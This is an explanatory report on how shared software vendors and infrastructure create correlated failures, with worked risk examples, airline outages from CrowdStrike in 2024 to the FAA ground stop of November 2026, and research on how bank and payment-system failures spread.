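Each of these reasons can be sound for the individual buyer and still leave everyone more exposed to a common-cause failure. Suppose a hundred firms each face a 1% chance per year of a serious software failure. If the causes are independent, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 per year. No firm fails in about 37% of years, and ten or more fail in the same year only about once in 13 million years. If all hundred firms instead buy from one vendor, and the only danger is a 1% yearly chance of that vendor's failure, the expected number is still one per year, but all hundred firms fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99.

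Each firm faces a 1% risk either way, so it has no reason of its own to pay for variety, although its choice adds to the danger for others. Four vendors serving 25 firms each would fall in between.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all hundred fail | Expected damage if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Effectively zero | 2 |
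| Four vendors, 25 firms each | 1 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 26 |
| One vendor | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Splitting the market between four vendors makes a large outage about four times as likely and a total one almost impossible. Whether that is an improvement depends on how damage grows with the number of firms that fail. If damage is proportional to that number, all three arrangements cause the same average damage. The last column assumes that damage grows with the square of the number, so ten firms failing together do a hundred times the damage of one. The true rate is unknown, but damage very likely grows faster than proportionally. When only some firms are down, their customers can often go to competitors, and a technician who has finished at one company can help at another, but neither is possible when every firm is down at once.

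In practice, firms that share a vendor still have failures of their own, and a faulty product does not always stop every customer's operations.

### The monoculture argument and the replies

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, all of which one disease can destroy. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably brought the word into computing in 1997, according to Daniel Geer in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*. Its best-known use is in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 24 September 2003), which argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a danger to security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group then fighting Microsoft's antitrust settlement, published the report. Geer, its lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @Stake after it appeared.

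Geer restated the case later that year in a short debate, Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003). He distinguished two risks to a whole country. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the GPS satellites or Fedwire, the American system for large payments between banks. Operators can protect such systems by paying for layers of defence and duplicates. The other is a cascade, in which each infected computer attacks the next. A cascade spreads most easily when computers are alike, because an attack that works on one works on the rest. Windows ran on nearly every desktop and, in Geer's view, had many flaws, so he concluded that only a variety of platforms would help.

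His argument was about contagious attacks, but uniformity is just as dangerous when a vendor sends out a faulty update, which can do damage even if the computers cannot reach each other.

Dave Aucsmith, then a security executive at Microsoft, replied that diversity has a cost. Companies standardise because one kind of computer is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a company that writes its own programs would have to rewrite them for each platform. He pointed out that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to protect themselves against a design defect grounding one type. Regulators did ground every Boeing 737 MAX in the world for such a defect in March 2019. But aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas no outside body had tested CrowdStrike's daily content updates.

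Aucsmith added that computers already had diversity where it mattered, in defences such as antivirus software and firewalls. The 2024 outage partly supports him, since computers with other vendors' security software kept working. But this diversity was mainly between organisations rather than within them.

Defenders of large vendors also argue that customers are safer with them, because a large vendor can hire better engineers, test more and see more attacks. Microsoft (2024) says that 80% to 90% of successful ransomware compromises start on devices that the organisation does not manage, and a company with one security system is less likely to overlook a machine than a company with several. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is plausible. If a single vendor halved each firm's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, each of the hundred firms would be better off, and the expected number of failures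 would also halve. But the chance of all hundred failing at once would be 0.5%, whereas with separate causes it was practically zero. If damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, the vendor could fail only about once in 5,000 years, one-fiftieth as often as each individual firm, for the shared arrangement to do no more damage on average.

Another objection to diversity is that it gives an organisation more flaws to defend against. Suppose a company runs half its work on each of two systems, and in a given year each system has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that attackers exploit. The chance that they get into at least one is 1.99%, almost double, and the chance that they get into both is 0.01%. Two systems are therefore worse for a company that mainly fears theft of customer records, because a thief needs only one way in, but far better for one that mainly fears a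 complete halt, as long as each half can work without the other. Much of the disagreement about monoculture arises because people have different losses in mind.

Small firms usually cannot run a mix of systems. A business with thirty employees and one technician can hardly run two operating systems and two security products, and would probably manage them badly. It would be much less of a burden for different firms to use different systems, because each would still run only one. But no small firm gains by choosing a less familiar product for the sake of the wider economy, so somebody else, perhaps a regulator or an insurer, would have to give it a reason to.

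### Evidence since 2003

Research on software flaws has mostly supported Geer's premise that different systems fail differently. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) examined about fifteen years of entries for eleven operating systems in the US government's vulnerability database and found that many pairs shared few flaws. Systems from the same family shared more, so replacing one version of Windows with another gains less than adding a different system. The study counted known flaws in the operating systems themselves, but computers with different operating systems may still run the same faulty application.

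In March 2006 Microsoft announced a way to introduce some variety without a second vendor. Windows Vista would arrange its code differently from one computer to the next, so that an attack written for one layout would tend to fail on another. Geer told CIO Insight for *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that Microsoft's direction gave him a sense of "total vindication", though he thought the risks of the monoculture itself had not changed. Varying the layout makes attacks harder but does little to protect against a vendor's own mistake, and it did not prevent the crashes of July 2024.

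The kind of contagion Geer feared has also occurred. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself between Windows computers in about 150 countries, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Organisations that had installed the patch were safe from that route, so prompt patching can protect a network whose computers all run the same software, provided a patch exists.

Much less evidence exists on the economic side of the dispute. Settling it would require comparing similar organisations, some with uniform software and some with varied software, over enough years to include several rare large failures. Nobody can run that experiment, and past failures are too few to replace it. Buyers' behaviour after the outage is easier to observe. CrowdStrike told investors that it had kept 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers in the quarter to October 2024. That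 figure overstates their satisfaction, because many were partway through long contracts and the company offered them extra products as compensation. Microsoft, which already had the largest share of the endpoint market, gained nearly three more percentage points that year.

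## Why airlines fail quickly and recover slowly

A scheduled flight depends on several separate computer systems, and losing any one of them can hold the aircraft at the gate. Some belong to the airline, while others come from suppliers that many airlines share. Repairing the failed system is only part of the recovery, because by then the aircraft, crews and passengers are in the wrong places.

### What has to work before a flight can leave

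The reservation system holds every booking. Many airlines rent theirs from the Spanish company Amadeus or the American company Sabre, while Delta runs its own. On the day of travel, the check-in system uses the bookings to issue boarding passes and bag tags, and records who has boarded. At many airports, airlines share desks and the software on them, which usually comes from Collins Aerospace or SITA.

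Crew scheduling software assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights. It tracks where each person is, which aircraft they may work on and how long they have been on duty. Specialist vendors sell it, though large airlines often adapt it heavily or write their own.

The weight-and-balance system works out whether the loaded aircraft is light enough to take off and whether its weight is in the right place. It finds the centre of gravity by multiplying each weight by its distance from a reference point near the nose, adding the results and dividing by the total weight. Suppose an aircraft and its fuel weigh 60 tonnes, centred 20 metres back, 15 tonnes of passengers sit around 21 metres back, and 5 tonnes of bags are in the forward hold at 14 metres. The centre of gravity is (60 × 20 + 15 × 21 + 5 × 14) ÷ 80, or 19.8 metres. If the loaders put the same bags in the rear hold at 28 metres, it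 moves back to 20.7 metres. On a typical single-aisle jet, the centre of gravity must stay within a range of only about a metre, so a pilot cannot safely leave without this figure.

Finally, the flight needs air traffic control, which usually has a single provider in each country. Controllers rely on radar, radio and the data links between their centres.

| System | Usual supplier | Manual fallback | What the fallback costs |
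|---|---|---|---|
| Reservations | Amadeus, Sabre or the airline | Passenger lists printed before the failure | Almost no rebooking |
| Check-in | The airline's software, often on desks shared through Collins Aerospace or SITA | Handwritten boarding passes and bag tags | Long queues |
| Crew scheduling | Specialist vendors or the airline | Phone calls and spreadsheets | Workable for dozens of crews, but not thousands |
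| Weight and balance | The airline or a specialist firm | Hand calculation with cautious margins | Slower departures, sometimes with less cargo |
| Air traffic control | One provider per country | Wider spacing between aircraft, or no departures | Much or all of the country's capacity |

A flight needs all of these systems, so the weakest fallback limits how much an airline can fly. If staff can check in 40% of passengers by hand and calculate the weights of 70% of flights, the airline can run at about 40% of its normal capacity.

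A fault at a shared supplier can disrupt competing airlines at the same time. On 1 April 2019 a fault at AeroData, a small American company that calculates weight and balance for airlines, delayed flights at several carriers, and Southwest held its departures for about 40 minutes.

### How a four-hour fault lasts for days

Duty limits turn a delay into a cancellation. American rules allow a two-pilot crew at most 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on when they start and how many flights they make. The pilots can agree to a limited extension, but they must then have at least ten hours' rest.

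A hypothetical airline has one hub and ten aircraft, each making four flights a day. An aircraft flies from the city where it spent the night to the hub, out to a second city, back to the hub and on to another city for the night. Each flight takes two and a half hours, including the time on the ground afterwards. The crew reports at 05:00, takes off at 06:00 and finishes at 16:00, so it works 11 hours against a limit of 12.

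One morning a computer fault holds every departure until 10:00. The aircraft reach the hub at 12:30 and the second city at 15:00. A third flight would keep the crews on duty until 17:30, a total of 12.5 hours, so they stop after the second. The airline has cancelled 20 of its 40 flights, and all ten aircraft are in the wrong cities. The next morning, ten flights have no aircraft, although the fault ended almost a day earlier.

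At 12:30 the airline could have skipped the trip to the second city and sent each aircraft straight from the hub to its overnight city. It would still have cancelled 20 flights that day, but none the next morning. Finding that plan is easy with ten aircraft. With hundreds, the scheduling system has to account for each pilot's qualifications, each crew's remaining hours and each aircraft's maintenance, and that system may itself be down.

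Rebooking passengers takes longer still. If each aircraft has 100 seats and is usually 85% full, the 20 cancelled flights leave 1,700 people waiting. A normal day's 40 flights have 600 empty seats. Even if any passenger could use any empty seat, clearing the backlog would take nearly three days. It takes longer in summer or before a holiday, when planes are fuller.

Southwest had a much larger breakdown of this kind in December 2022. A winter storm forced so many schedule changes that its crew scheduling software could not keep up, and staff had to find crews by telephone. The airline cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded some two million passengers, while most of its competitors recovered from the storm within days.

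### Delta, American and United in July 2024

The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 crashed Windows computers at all three airlines in the same hour, which makes their recoveries unusually easy to compare. The daily figures are rounded because flight trackers differ on whether to include regional partners.

American cancelled about 400 flights on Friday 19 July and a few dozen on Saturday. United cancelled roughly 700 on Friday and several hundred more over the weekend, and was close to normal on Monday. Delta cancelled about 1,200 flights on Friday and a similar number on each of the next three days, then around 500 on Tuesday and around 50 on Wednesday. Delta put the total, including its regional partners, at about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting more than 1.3 million customers. It estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue and spent an extra $170 million, but saved $50 million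 on fuel.

The number of crashed computers explains only part of why Delta cancelled more flights than United. Delta's lawyers counted 37,000 computers, while United reported repairing about 26,000. Delta had around 1.4 times as many computers to fix but cancelled several times as many flights.

Delta said that one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused, so the airline could not reliably match crews to flights even after its computers were running again. In the hub example, an airline with this problem could not work out the better plan at 12:30.

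### The dispute over Delta's five days

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, blamed CrowdStrike for releasing an untested update, and the airline threatened to sue both CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Delta said that about 60% of its most important applications, including their backups, depended on both Windows and CrowdStrike. The backups therefore had the same weakness as the systems they were meant to replace.

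CrowdStrike's lawyers replied in August 2024 that Delta should explain why its competitors had recovered faster. They said CrowdStrike had offered help on site and Delta had told it none was needed. Delta answered that the only offer from CrowdStrike's chief executive came late on Monday 22 July, after Delta had restored its critical systems.

Microsoft's lawyers said the company had offered free help every day from 19 to 23 July and Delta had turned it down. They also argued that Delta had modernised its technology less than American and United had, and that its crew-tracking system ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM, rather than on Windows. Delta said it had invested billions of dollars in technology since 2016.

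Most of the evidence is in lawyers' letters, and each party had hundreds of millions of dollars or its reputation at stake, but their claims are easier to reconcile than the letters suggest. CrowdStrike's file started the outage, and Delta would have operated normally that Friday without it. The same file disrupted American for about a day and United for about three, so Delta's extra days of disruption probably had more to do with its own systems, especially crew tracking. The crew-tracking tool could have failed even if it did not run on Windows, because the Windows programs around it may have stopped and then sent it several days' worth of changes at once.

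Delta sued CrowdStrike on 25 October 2024 in a state court in Fulton County, Georgia, where the airline is based. CrowdStrike filed its own case in federal court, arguing that their contract limited its liability. Its lawyers have put that limit in the single-digit millions of dollars, while Delta is claiming more than $500 million. Such limits often do not apply when a company is found grossly negligent, so much of the case depends on how careless CrowdStrike was in releasing the update.

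In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue most of its claims, including gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether they were right. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. The trespass claim rests on Delta's argument that it had turned off automatic updates and so had never agreed to receive the July file. CrowdStrike's update settings did not cover pattern files such as this one.

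On 23 July 2024 the US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into whether Delta was treating stranded passengers as the law required, including by paying refunds. The department closed it in June 2026, iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The closure does not settle the lawsuit over who should pay for the outage.

### The attack on Collins Aerospace

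Late on 19 September 2025, criminals attacked MUSE, the Collins Aerospace software that lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Its failure disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports, and to a lesser extent Dublin. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the cause was ransomware. British police arrested a man a few days later and released him on bail.

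Staff wrote out boarding passes and bag tags by hand or used laptops. Online check-in kept working, so passengers with only hand luggage were largely unaffected. Airlines with their own backup systems also did better. On Monday 22 September, the third day after the attack on its supplier Collins, Brussels Airport, which relied heavily on MUSE, asked airlines to cancel half of its 276 departures because Collins had not yet delivered a secure version of the software.

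Recovering from an attack also differs from recovering from a faulty update because intruders may still be in the system. According to internal Heathrow messages obtained by the BBC, Collins rebuilt and restarted its systems, then found the intruders still inside. CrowdStrike, by contrast, could be sure that no one would sabotage its corrected file. Collins's parent company, RTX, said the affected software ran outside its corporate network, which may have kept the attack from spreading further into the company.

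No aircraft was at risk, and the airlines' schedules and crews were intact. That limited the damage because airlines knew where everybody was and could plan around slow check-in.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all departures in the country. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The 2023 stop followed a contractor's accidental deletion of files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots, and lasted about an hour and a half.

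This time the fault was in the network that carries radar and radio data between control facilities. The FAA owns it and the defence contractor L3Harris operates it. CircleID's *FAA Nationwide Ground Stop Raises Concerns Over Aging Telecommunications Infrastructure* emphasises that the network is dedicated and separate from the public internet. Roughly 3,500 flights were in the air when the order came, according to WOND Radio's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026), a copy of an ABC News timeline. Those flights continued and landed.

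Reports put the length of the stop at anything from "more than four hours" to "about five hours", mostly because they count from different times. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the technical problem to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The agency ordered the stop at 3:54 p.m. and announced its end at 8:15 p.m., though CircleID dates the formal cancellation to 8:19 p.m. The stop therefore lasted about four hours and 20 minutes, and the underlying fault about four and three-quarter hours. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) probably rounded the latter to five.

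Reports differ on how many control centres were affected. The FAA first spoke of "multiple" regional centres. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that day that the problem affected all of them, which CircleID gives as 22. Three days later, EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported FAA figures of 17 centres and several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports. The later figure is probably the better count of centres with unstable data. The ground stop covered the whole country, so it also applied to airports under unaffected centres.

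The cancellation counts cover different flights and different times. FlightAware, a tracking company, had counted 3,719 cancellations and 10,218 delays by 7 p.m., while the stop was still in force. It counted nearly 8,000 cancellations for the whole day, according to AiSeek's *FAA nationwide ground stop disrupts thousands of flights after communications failure* (2026), a weak source because it is an automated news summary. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, 9,082 of them by major airlines, and said that some were unrelated to the stop. A reasonable estimate for the main airlines is 8,000 to 9,000, before subtracting the unrelated cancellations. By either count, airlines in one country probably cancelled more flights that day than the 6,855 cancelled worldwide on the day of the CrowdStrike outage.

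Investigators had not found the root cause by 16 November. Duffy said that a contractor had been replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) identifies the contractor as L3Harris. EconoTimes reports that the old network was receiving bursts of about 1,000 connection attempts in four to five seconds. The FAA's first review identified a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as possible sources. Officials were considering user error, a faulty installation or a faulty router as possible causes. CBS News's sources described an update that made the network restart and crash.

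These accounts fit a cascading failure, in which one site's equipment overloaded older switches that the rest of the network needed. Technicians restored stability by reducing the load on the old equipment, which supports that reading, while the newer equipment had kept working. Delta's chief executive also blamed human error and faulty equipment and saw no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Delta CEO Ed Bastian believes 'human error' and faulty equipment led to ...*

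Recovery followed the pattern of the hub example. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta resumes departures after FAA ground stop, warns of slow reset* (2026) reported that Delta resumed flights that night but warned that it would need time to reset aircraft and crews. FlightAware counted more than 4,500 further cancellations by 1 p.m. on Saturday, about 17 hours after departures resumed. On Monday afternoon there were still more than 340 cancellations, although some would have happened anyway.

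### United on 16 November and Delta on 22 November

United's failure began that same Monday. Pilots lost messaging with the airline and could not get the final weights of their aircraft, according to a pilots' union memo quoted in ABC News' *United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights* (2026). The failure did not affect flights in the air or the regional network, United Express. One pilot in Houston asked the control tower for permission to wait at the gate until the system came back. According to KSL's *United Airlines says it resolved a technology issue that affected departing flights*, United fixed the fault about an hour and a half after the first reports, and FlightAware showed 418 delayed flights late that afternoon.

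United did not disclose which system had failed in 2026. In August 2025, a fault in Unimatic, which the airline has used since the 1970s for flight data including weights, delayed 35% of its flights and led it to cancel 7%. The 2026 failure had similar symptoms, but that does not prove Unimatic caused it.

On Sunday 22 November, at the start of Thanksgiving week, the automation that calculates weight and balance for Delta's departing flights failed, and staff worked around it by hand. By evening FlightAware showed 58% of Delta's flights delayed, about 2,000, and 3% cancelled, according to Stengle (2026), in *Automation system problem at Delta causes flight delays as Americans travel*. By 9:30 p.m. 6% were cancelled, according to CNN, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Delta Air Lines Latest to Suffer Major Technical Glitch* (2026). Ryan's *Delta Weight-and-Balance Outage Delays More Than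 1,600 Flights* (2026) gives a lower number of delays. Delta attributed about 70% of the disruption to the fault and the rest to bad weather, so the fault accounts for about 1,400 of the 2,000 delays.

Even at 6%, Delta cancelled only about 200 flights, compared with roughly 1,200 a day in July 2024. The manual fallback was slow, but it kept aircraft and crews moving along their planned routes, so Delta never had to rebuild the whole schedule. Delays still spread through queues. James Joyner, who writes Outside the Beltway, was flying from Atlanta to Washington that day, and his announced 15-minute delay grew to three hours. Air traffic control then held departures for nearly another hour because too many aircraft were trying to leave, and after landing he had to wait for a free gate.

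Another disruption at Delta on 3 December delayed a few early flights. Delta did not disclose the cause, according to EconoTimes' *Delta Says Systems Restored After Second Technology Disruption* (2026). It is unsettled whether hurried security patching contributed to the November failures.

### Vendor failures and operators' own

| Event | What failed | Whose failure | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
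| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Security software on Windows | The vendor's, by accident; the length of Delta's recovery was probably largely its own | Many airlines worldwide |
| Collins Aerospace, September 2025 | Shared check-in software | The vendor's, through an attack | Several European airports |
| Ground stop, 13 November 2026 | Air traffic data network | The FAA's own network, run by a contractor; cause undetermined | Every airline flying in the United States |
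| United, 16 November 2026 | Crew messaging and final weights | Apparently United's own; cause undisclosed | One airline |
| Delta, 22 November 2026 | Weight-and-balance automation | Apparently Delta's own; cause undisclosed | One airline |

The last two entries are provisional because an airline's own system may contain a supplier's software, and neither company has described the fault in detail. The failures that airlines apparently caused themselves each disrupted only one carrier, whose passengers could at least look for seats on another. The FAA's failure did not involve a commercial product that airlines had chosen, but it reached further than Collins's because no airline can switch to another air traffic control service.

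The contractor's part in the ground stop also resembles an earlier failure. In September 2025 a five-hour stop hit both main Dallas airports after repeated faults in a data service from the telephone company Frontier. The FAA had paid for a backup route, but it said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backup connections worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

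## How a vendor failure reaches banks, payments and markets

Banks use much of the same software as airlines, but the CrowdStrike outage did far less damage in finance. It mostly hit the systems customers use to reach their banks, while the systems that move money between banks kept running. A longer failure could do more harm, because banks pay one another largely with money they expect to receive the same day. One bank's computer fault can therefore leave other banks short of cash even if their own computers work.

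### What failed on 19 July 2024 and what kept running

In South Africa, at least two major banks lost services for several hours, and customers could not use cash machines or pay by card at grocery stores and petrol stations, according to Fortune (2024). Kiplinger's *How the Tech Outage Impacted Banks and Finances* reported that the Brazilian bank Bradesco had unstable digital services. In North America, TD Bank sent customers to branches and cash machines while it restored its online systems, and the broker Charles Schwab warned that some online functions might be slow or unavailable, Quartz reported. Deutsche Bank had a backlog of unpublished research reports, and the data company S&P Global had problems on many of its platforms, according to American Banker's *Bankers go home after outages sweep globe*.

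Central financial systems largely kept working. The Federal Reserve said its critical systems were operating normally, according to Banking Dive. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank reported no direct effect on their systems, and Payments Canada told its members in an *Alert* that payments were still flowing. The New York Stock Exchange opened as usual. Trading in London also ran normally, but the exchange's news service, which British companies use to publish announcements to the market, stopped working. Visa found no fault in its own processing but heard from customers who could not pay, so the trouble was probably at their banks or at the shops.

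The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reviewed the outage and found that it caused minimal harm to consumers and hit no part of the industry harder than the others. Some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption. Link, the British cash-machine network, reported a jump in withdrawals on the morning of the outage, according to FStech's *FCA tells financial firms to increase operational resilience after CrowdStrike chaos*.

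The CrowdStrike outage disrupted finance relatively little, partly because large banks often keep customers' balances on mainframes, big central computers that do not run Windows. Banks can also send delayed payments later the same day and then only have to work through the backlog, whereas airlines have to move aircraft and crews back into place. Customers could use cash or a card from another bank.

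The timing also helped. The faulty file went out more than nine hours before the New York Stock Exchange opened, and because it was a Friday, most banks had the weekend for repairs. The day before the outage, a separate fault had stopped CHAPS, the system British banks use for large payments, according to Finextra. If CHAPS had failed a day later, British banks would have faced both problems at once.

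### How one bank's fault leaves others short

A bank's reserves are the money in its account at the central bank. American banks make large payments through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve system that moves reserves between accounts immediately and irreversibly. According to *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day in 2018, while all banks together held around $2 trillion in reserves. The average dollar of reserves therefore moved more than once a day, and most banks relied on incoming payments to fund their outgoing ones.

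A bank whose computers have failed cannot send payments, but Fedwire still credits its account with payments from other banks. The money accumulates there and stops circulating.

Suppose banks A, B and C each start the day with $10 billion. A owes B $30 billion and C $10 billion. B owes A $20 billion and C $20 billion. C owes A $20 billion and B $10 billion. Each bank receives as much as it pays, so on a normal day they make $110 billion of payments and all finish with $10 billion.

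Now A's computers fail for the whole day. B has $10 billion, receives $10 billion from C and owes $40 billion, so it is $20 billion short. If the central bank lends B that amount, B and C can make all their payments, and A finishes the day with $50 billion it cannot use. If nobody lends to B, it may keep its cash and send nothing, leaving C with only its own $10 billion to cover $30 billion of payments.

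| What happens (figures in billions of dollars) | Payments made | A's closing balance | B's closing balance | C's closing balance | Central bank loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 110 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cannot send, and the central bank lends to B | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A cannot send, B sends nothing, and C pays A what it can | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A cannot send, and B and C stop paying A but still pay each other | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

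A's fault blocks $40 billion of payments directly. When B holds back, B and C fail to make another $60 billion of payments that their own computers could have sent. The response in the last row avoids both the loan and the gridlock between B and C, but it works only if they know that A is the source of the problem. A bank under attack may not want to admit the problem, or may not yet know how serious it is. In practice, the Federal Reserve lets sound banks overdraw their accounts during the day, so a shortage becomes urgent mainly towards the close.

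### The New York Fed's simulation

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ran this kind of experiment on Fedwire's records for 2018. The five most active banks sent close to half of all payments by value. For each day of the year, the economists assumed that one of those five could receive payments but not send any. They left the other banks' payments unchanged and recalculated every bank's closing balance.

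A bank counted as impaired if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. For example, a bank with an average of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $1.5 billion would be impaired below $7 billion. Such a bank is unusually short of cash, but it may still be able to pay everyone and is not necessarily close to insolvency.

On average, 6% of banks became impaired, but because most of them were large, they held 38% of banking assets, excluding the attacked bank. The 2022 journal version by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee lowers the average to 31% of the network.

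The economists then assumed that banks would hoard cash. Each bank stopped sending payments for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming ones by more than they had at any minute in 2018. This added only about 1% to the number of impaired banks, but the value of missed payments rose to more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. The comparison with output makes the loss sound larger than it is, because Fedwire ordinarily carries around 34 times daily output, much of it banks and investors moving money among themselves. The missed payments come to about 7% of a day's total, and many would go through later.

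Eisenbach and colleagues also used regulators' lists of important service providers' customers to simulate an attack on one company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks. In the simulation, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired. That share appears to include the company's own clients, which the model treats as impaired from the start, so it is not directly comparable with the 38%.

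Small banks failing together could also push one of the top five below its threshold. The economists found a group of banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, that could do this on 23 of the year's 250 working days. When they added the American branches of foreign banks, which are often small but make very large payments, the number rose to 180 days. On half of those days, the failure of one or two institutions was enough.

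If the attack on a top-five bank lasted five days, the impaired share of assets grew from just over 30% to almost 60%. The cash needed to bring impaired banks back to their thresholds grew from $122 billion to about $1 trillion, more than a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.

These results are for an extreme case. The attacked bank sends no payments, has no manual fallback and gets no help, and in the basic version the other banks keep paying it. Some other assumptions make the damage look smaller, since the model leaves out customers who rush to withdraw their money and payments that nobody can reconstruct.

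The impact was about 63% greater on the worst day of 2018 for each of the five banks than on an average day, though an attacker would need inside knowledge to pick that day. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) criticises earlier research for treating cyber incidents and financial conditions as independent, because an attacker could wait until markets were already under strain.

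### A real attack on a supplier to banks

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies an actual attack on a company that provides core technology to banks. The company's name, the dates and the type of attack are confidential. The company took its systems offline after discovering the attack to limit the damage, and some of its client banks lost their usual way of sending Fedwire payments for several days.

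Kotidis and Schreft compared the change in the client banks' payments with the change at other banks over the same days, to control for anything that affected all banks, such as a busy date. On the first and worst day, the clients sent 33% fewer payments than the other banks, and 46% less by value.

The clients could fall back on several more manual ways to send Fedwire payments, though a bank's staff need prior authorisation to use them, and the banks were slow to switch. As the day went on, staff sent the largest payments first. The Federal Reserve agreed to keep Fedwire open into the evening, which let the clients send 6% more by value on the first day. The outage stopped 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day, and would have stopped 0.7% without these measures.

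The shortage still spread to banks that had never used the company. Banks that normally relied more on payments from its clients received less money. Smaller banks with low reserves tended to borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks. Larger banks borrowed from each other, and the very largest ran down their reserves. These banks caught up on their own payments in the evenings, so they did not pass a significant shortage on to others. The 2025 journal version by Kotidis and Schreft adds that large banks coped better.

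The attack confirms that the contagion in the New York Fed's model happens in practice, and that ordinary contingency plans can cut the damage by more than half. It is weaker evidence of how bad a large failure would be, because the clients accounted for under 1% of Fedwire payments, while a top-five bank sends about 10% on average.

### ION and the derivatives brokers

On 31 January 2023, ransomware hit ION Cleared Derivatives, part of a financial software group based in Dublin. Brokers use its software to process futures and options trades after they are made. The buyer and seller of a futures contract agree to trade at a fixed price on a later date, and both must put up collateral, called margin, which changes daily with the market price. A broker with thousands of clients needs software to match every trade to the right client and work out how much margin each client owes.

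The attack affected 42 of ION's clients. Several European and American banks and brokers had to process trades by hand, and StoneX Financial, a London broker, reported that it could not check payments and transfers, as Kotidis and Schreft recount. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks because some brokers could not supply accurate figures.

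The exchanges stayed open, and the US Treasury did not consider the attack on ION a systemic risk. But the company was small compared with its customers and little known outside the industry. The brokers lacked records rather than money, so a central bank loan would not have helped. If prices had moved sharply that week, a broker that could not tell which clients owed it margin might have built up large losses before noticing.

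Missing records can leave a firm short of money. In November 2023, ransomware disrupted the Chinese bank ICBC's American unit, which handles trades in US government bonds and short-term loans secured on them. The unit could not settle its trades normally and reportedly owed BNY Mellon, which settles most such trades, $9 billion until ICBC supplied more capital. The attack briefly affected the whole market in those bonds, according to Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025) in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers*.

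### Suppliers that nearly every bank shares

Chang and colleagues, most of them at the Federal Reserve, looked for other companies whose failure would hit many financial firms at once. They used data from CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, on the 100 largest American banks and the 100 largest non-bank financial firms, such as insurers and asset managers, and identified about 200 important shared suppliers. Five services, including Amazon's cloud, Cloudflare and Microsoft's email system, had links to at least 95 firms in each group.

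CyberCube scores companies on exposure to attack and on security, which it judges mostly from signs visible over the internet, such as unpatched software. About 55% of the shared suppliers were high-risk on both scores, compared with 42% of the non-bank firms and 27% of the banks. The exposure score rises with a company's size, so a very large supplier may be rated high-risk partly for that reason. The scores predict incidents, but they explain only about 1% of the variation.

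The economists then ran 50,000 simulations for each of 24 disasters. In the worst 0.1% of cases, destructive malware at a cloud provider cost the 100 banks at least $43.5 billion, while the median loss was $0.2 billion. At the same one-in-a-thousand level, the worst disaster for banks, a data theft from an online shopping platform, costs $83.9 billion, or about 24 times the equivalent figure for a year of routine incidents. Chang and colleagues also give a total of $231 billion, 66 times the routine figure, but it adds together the six worst disasters, which are separate events. The simulations leave out spillovers from one firm to another, so they exclude the payment shortages that Kotidis and Schreft observed.

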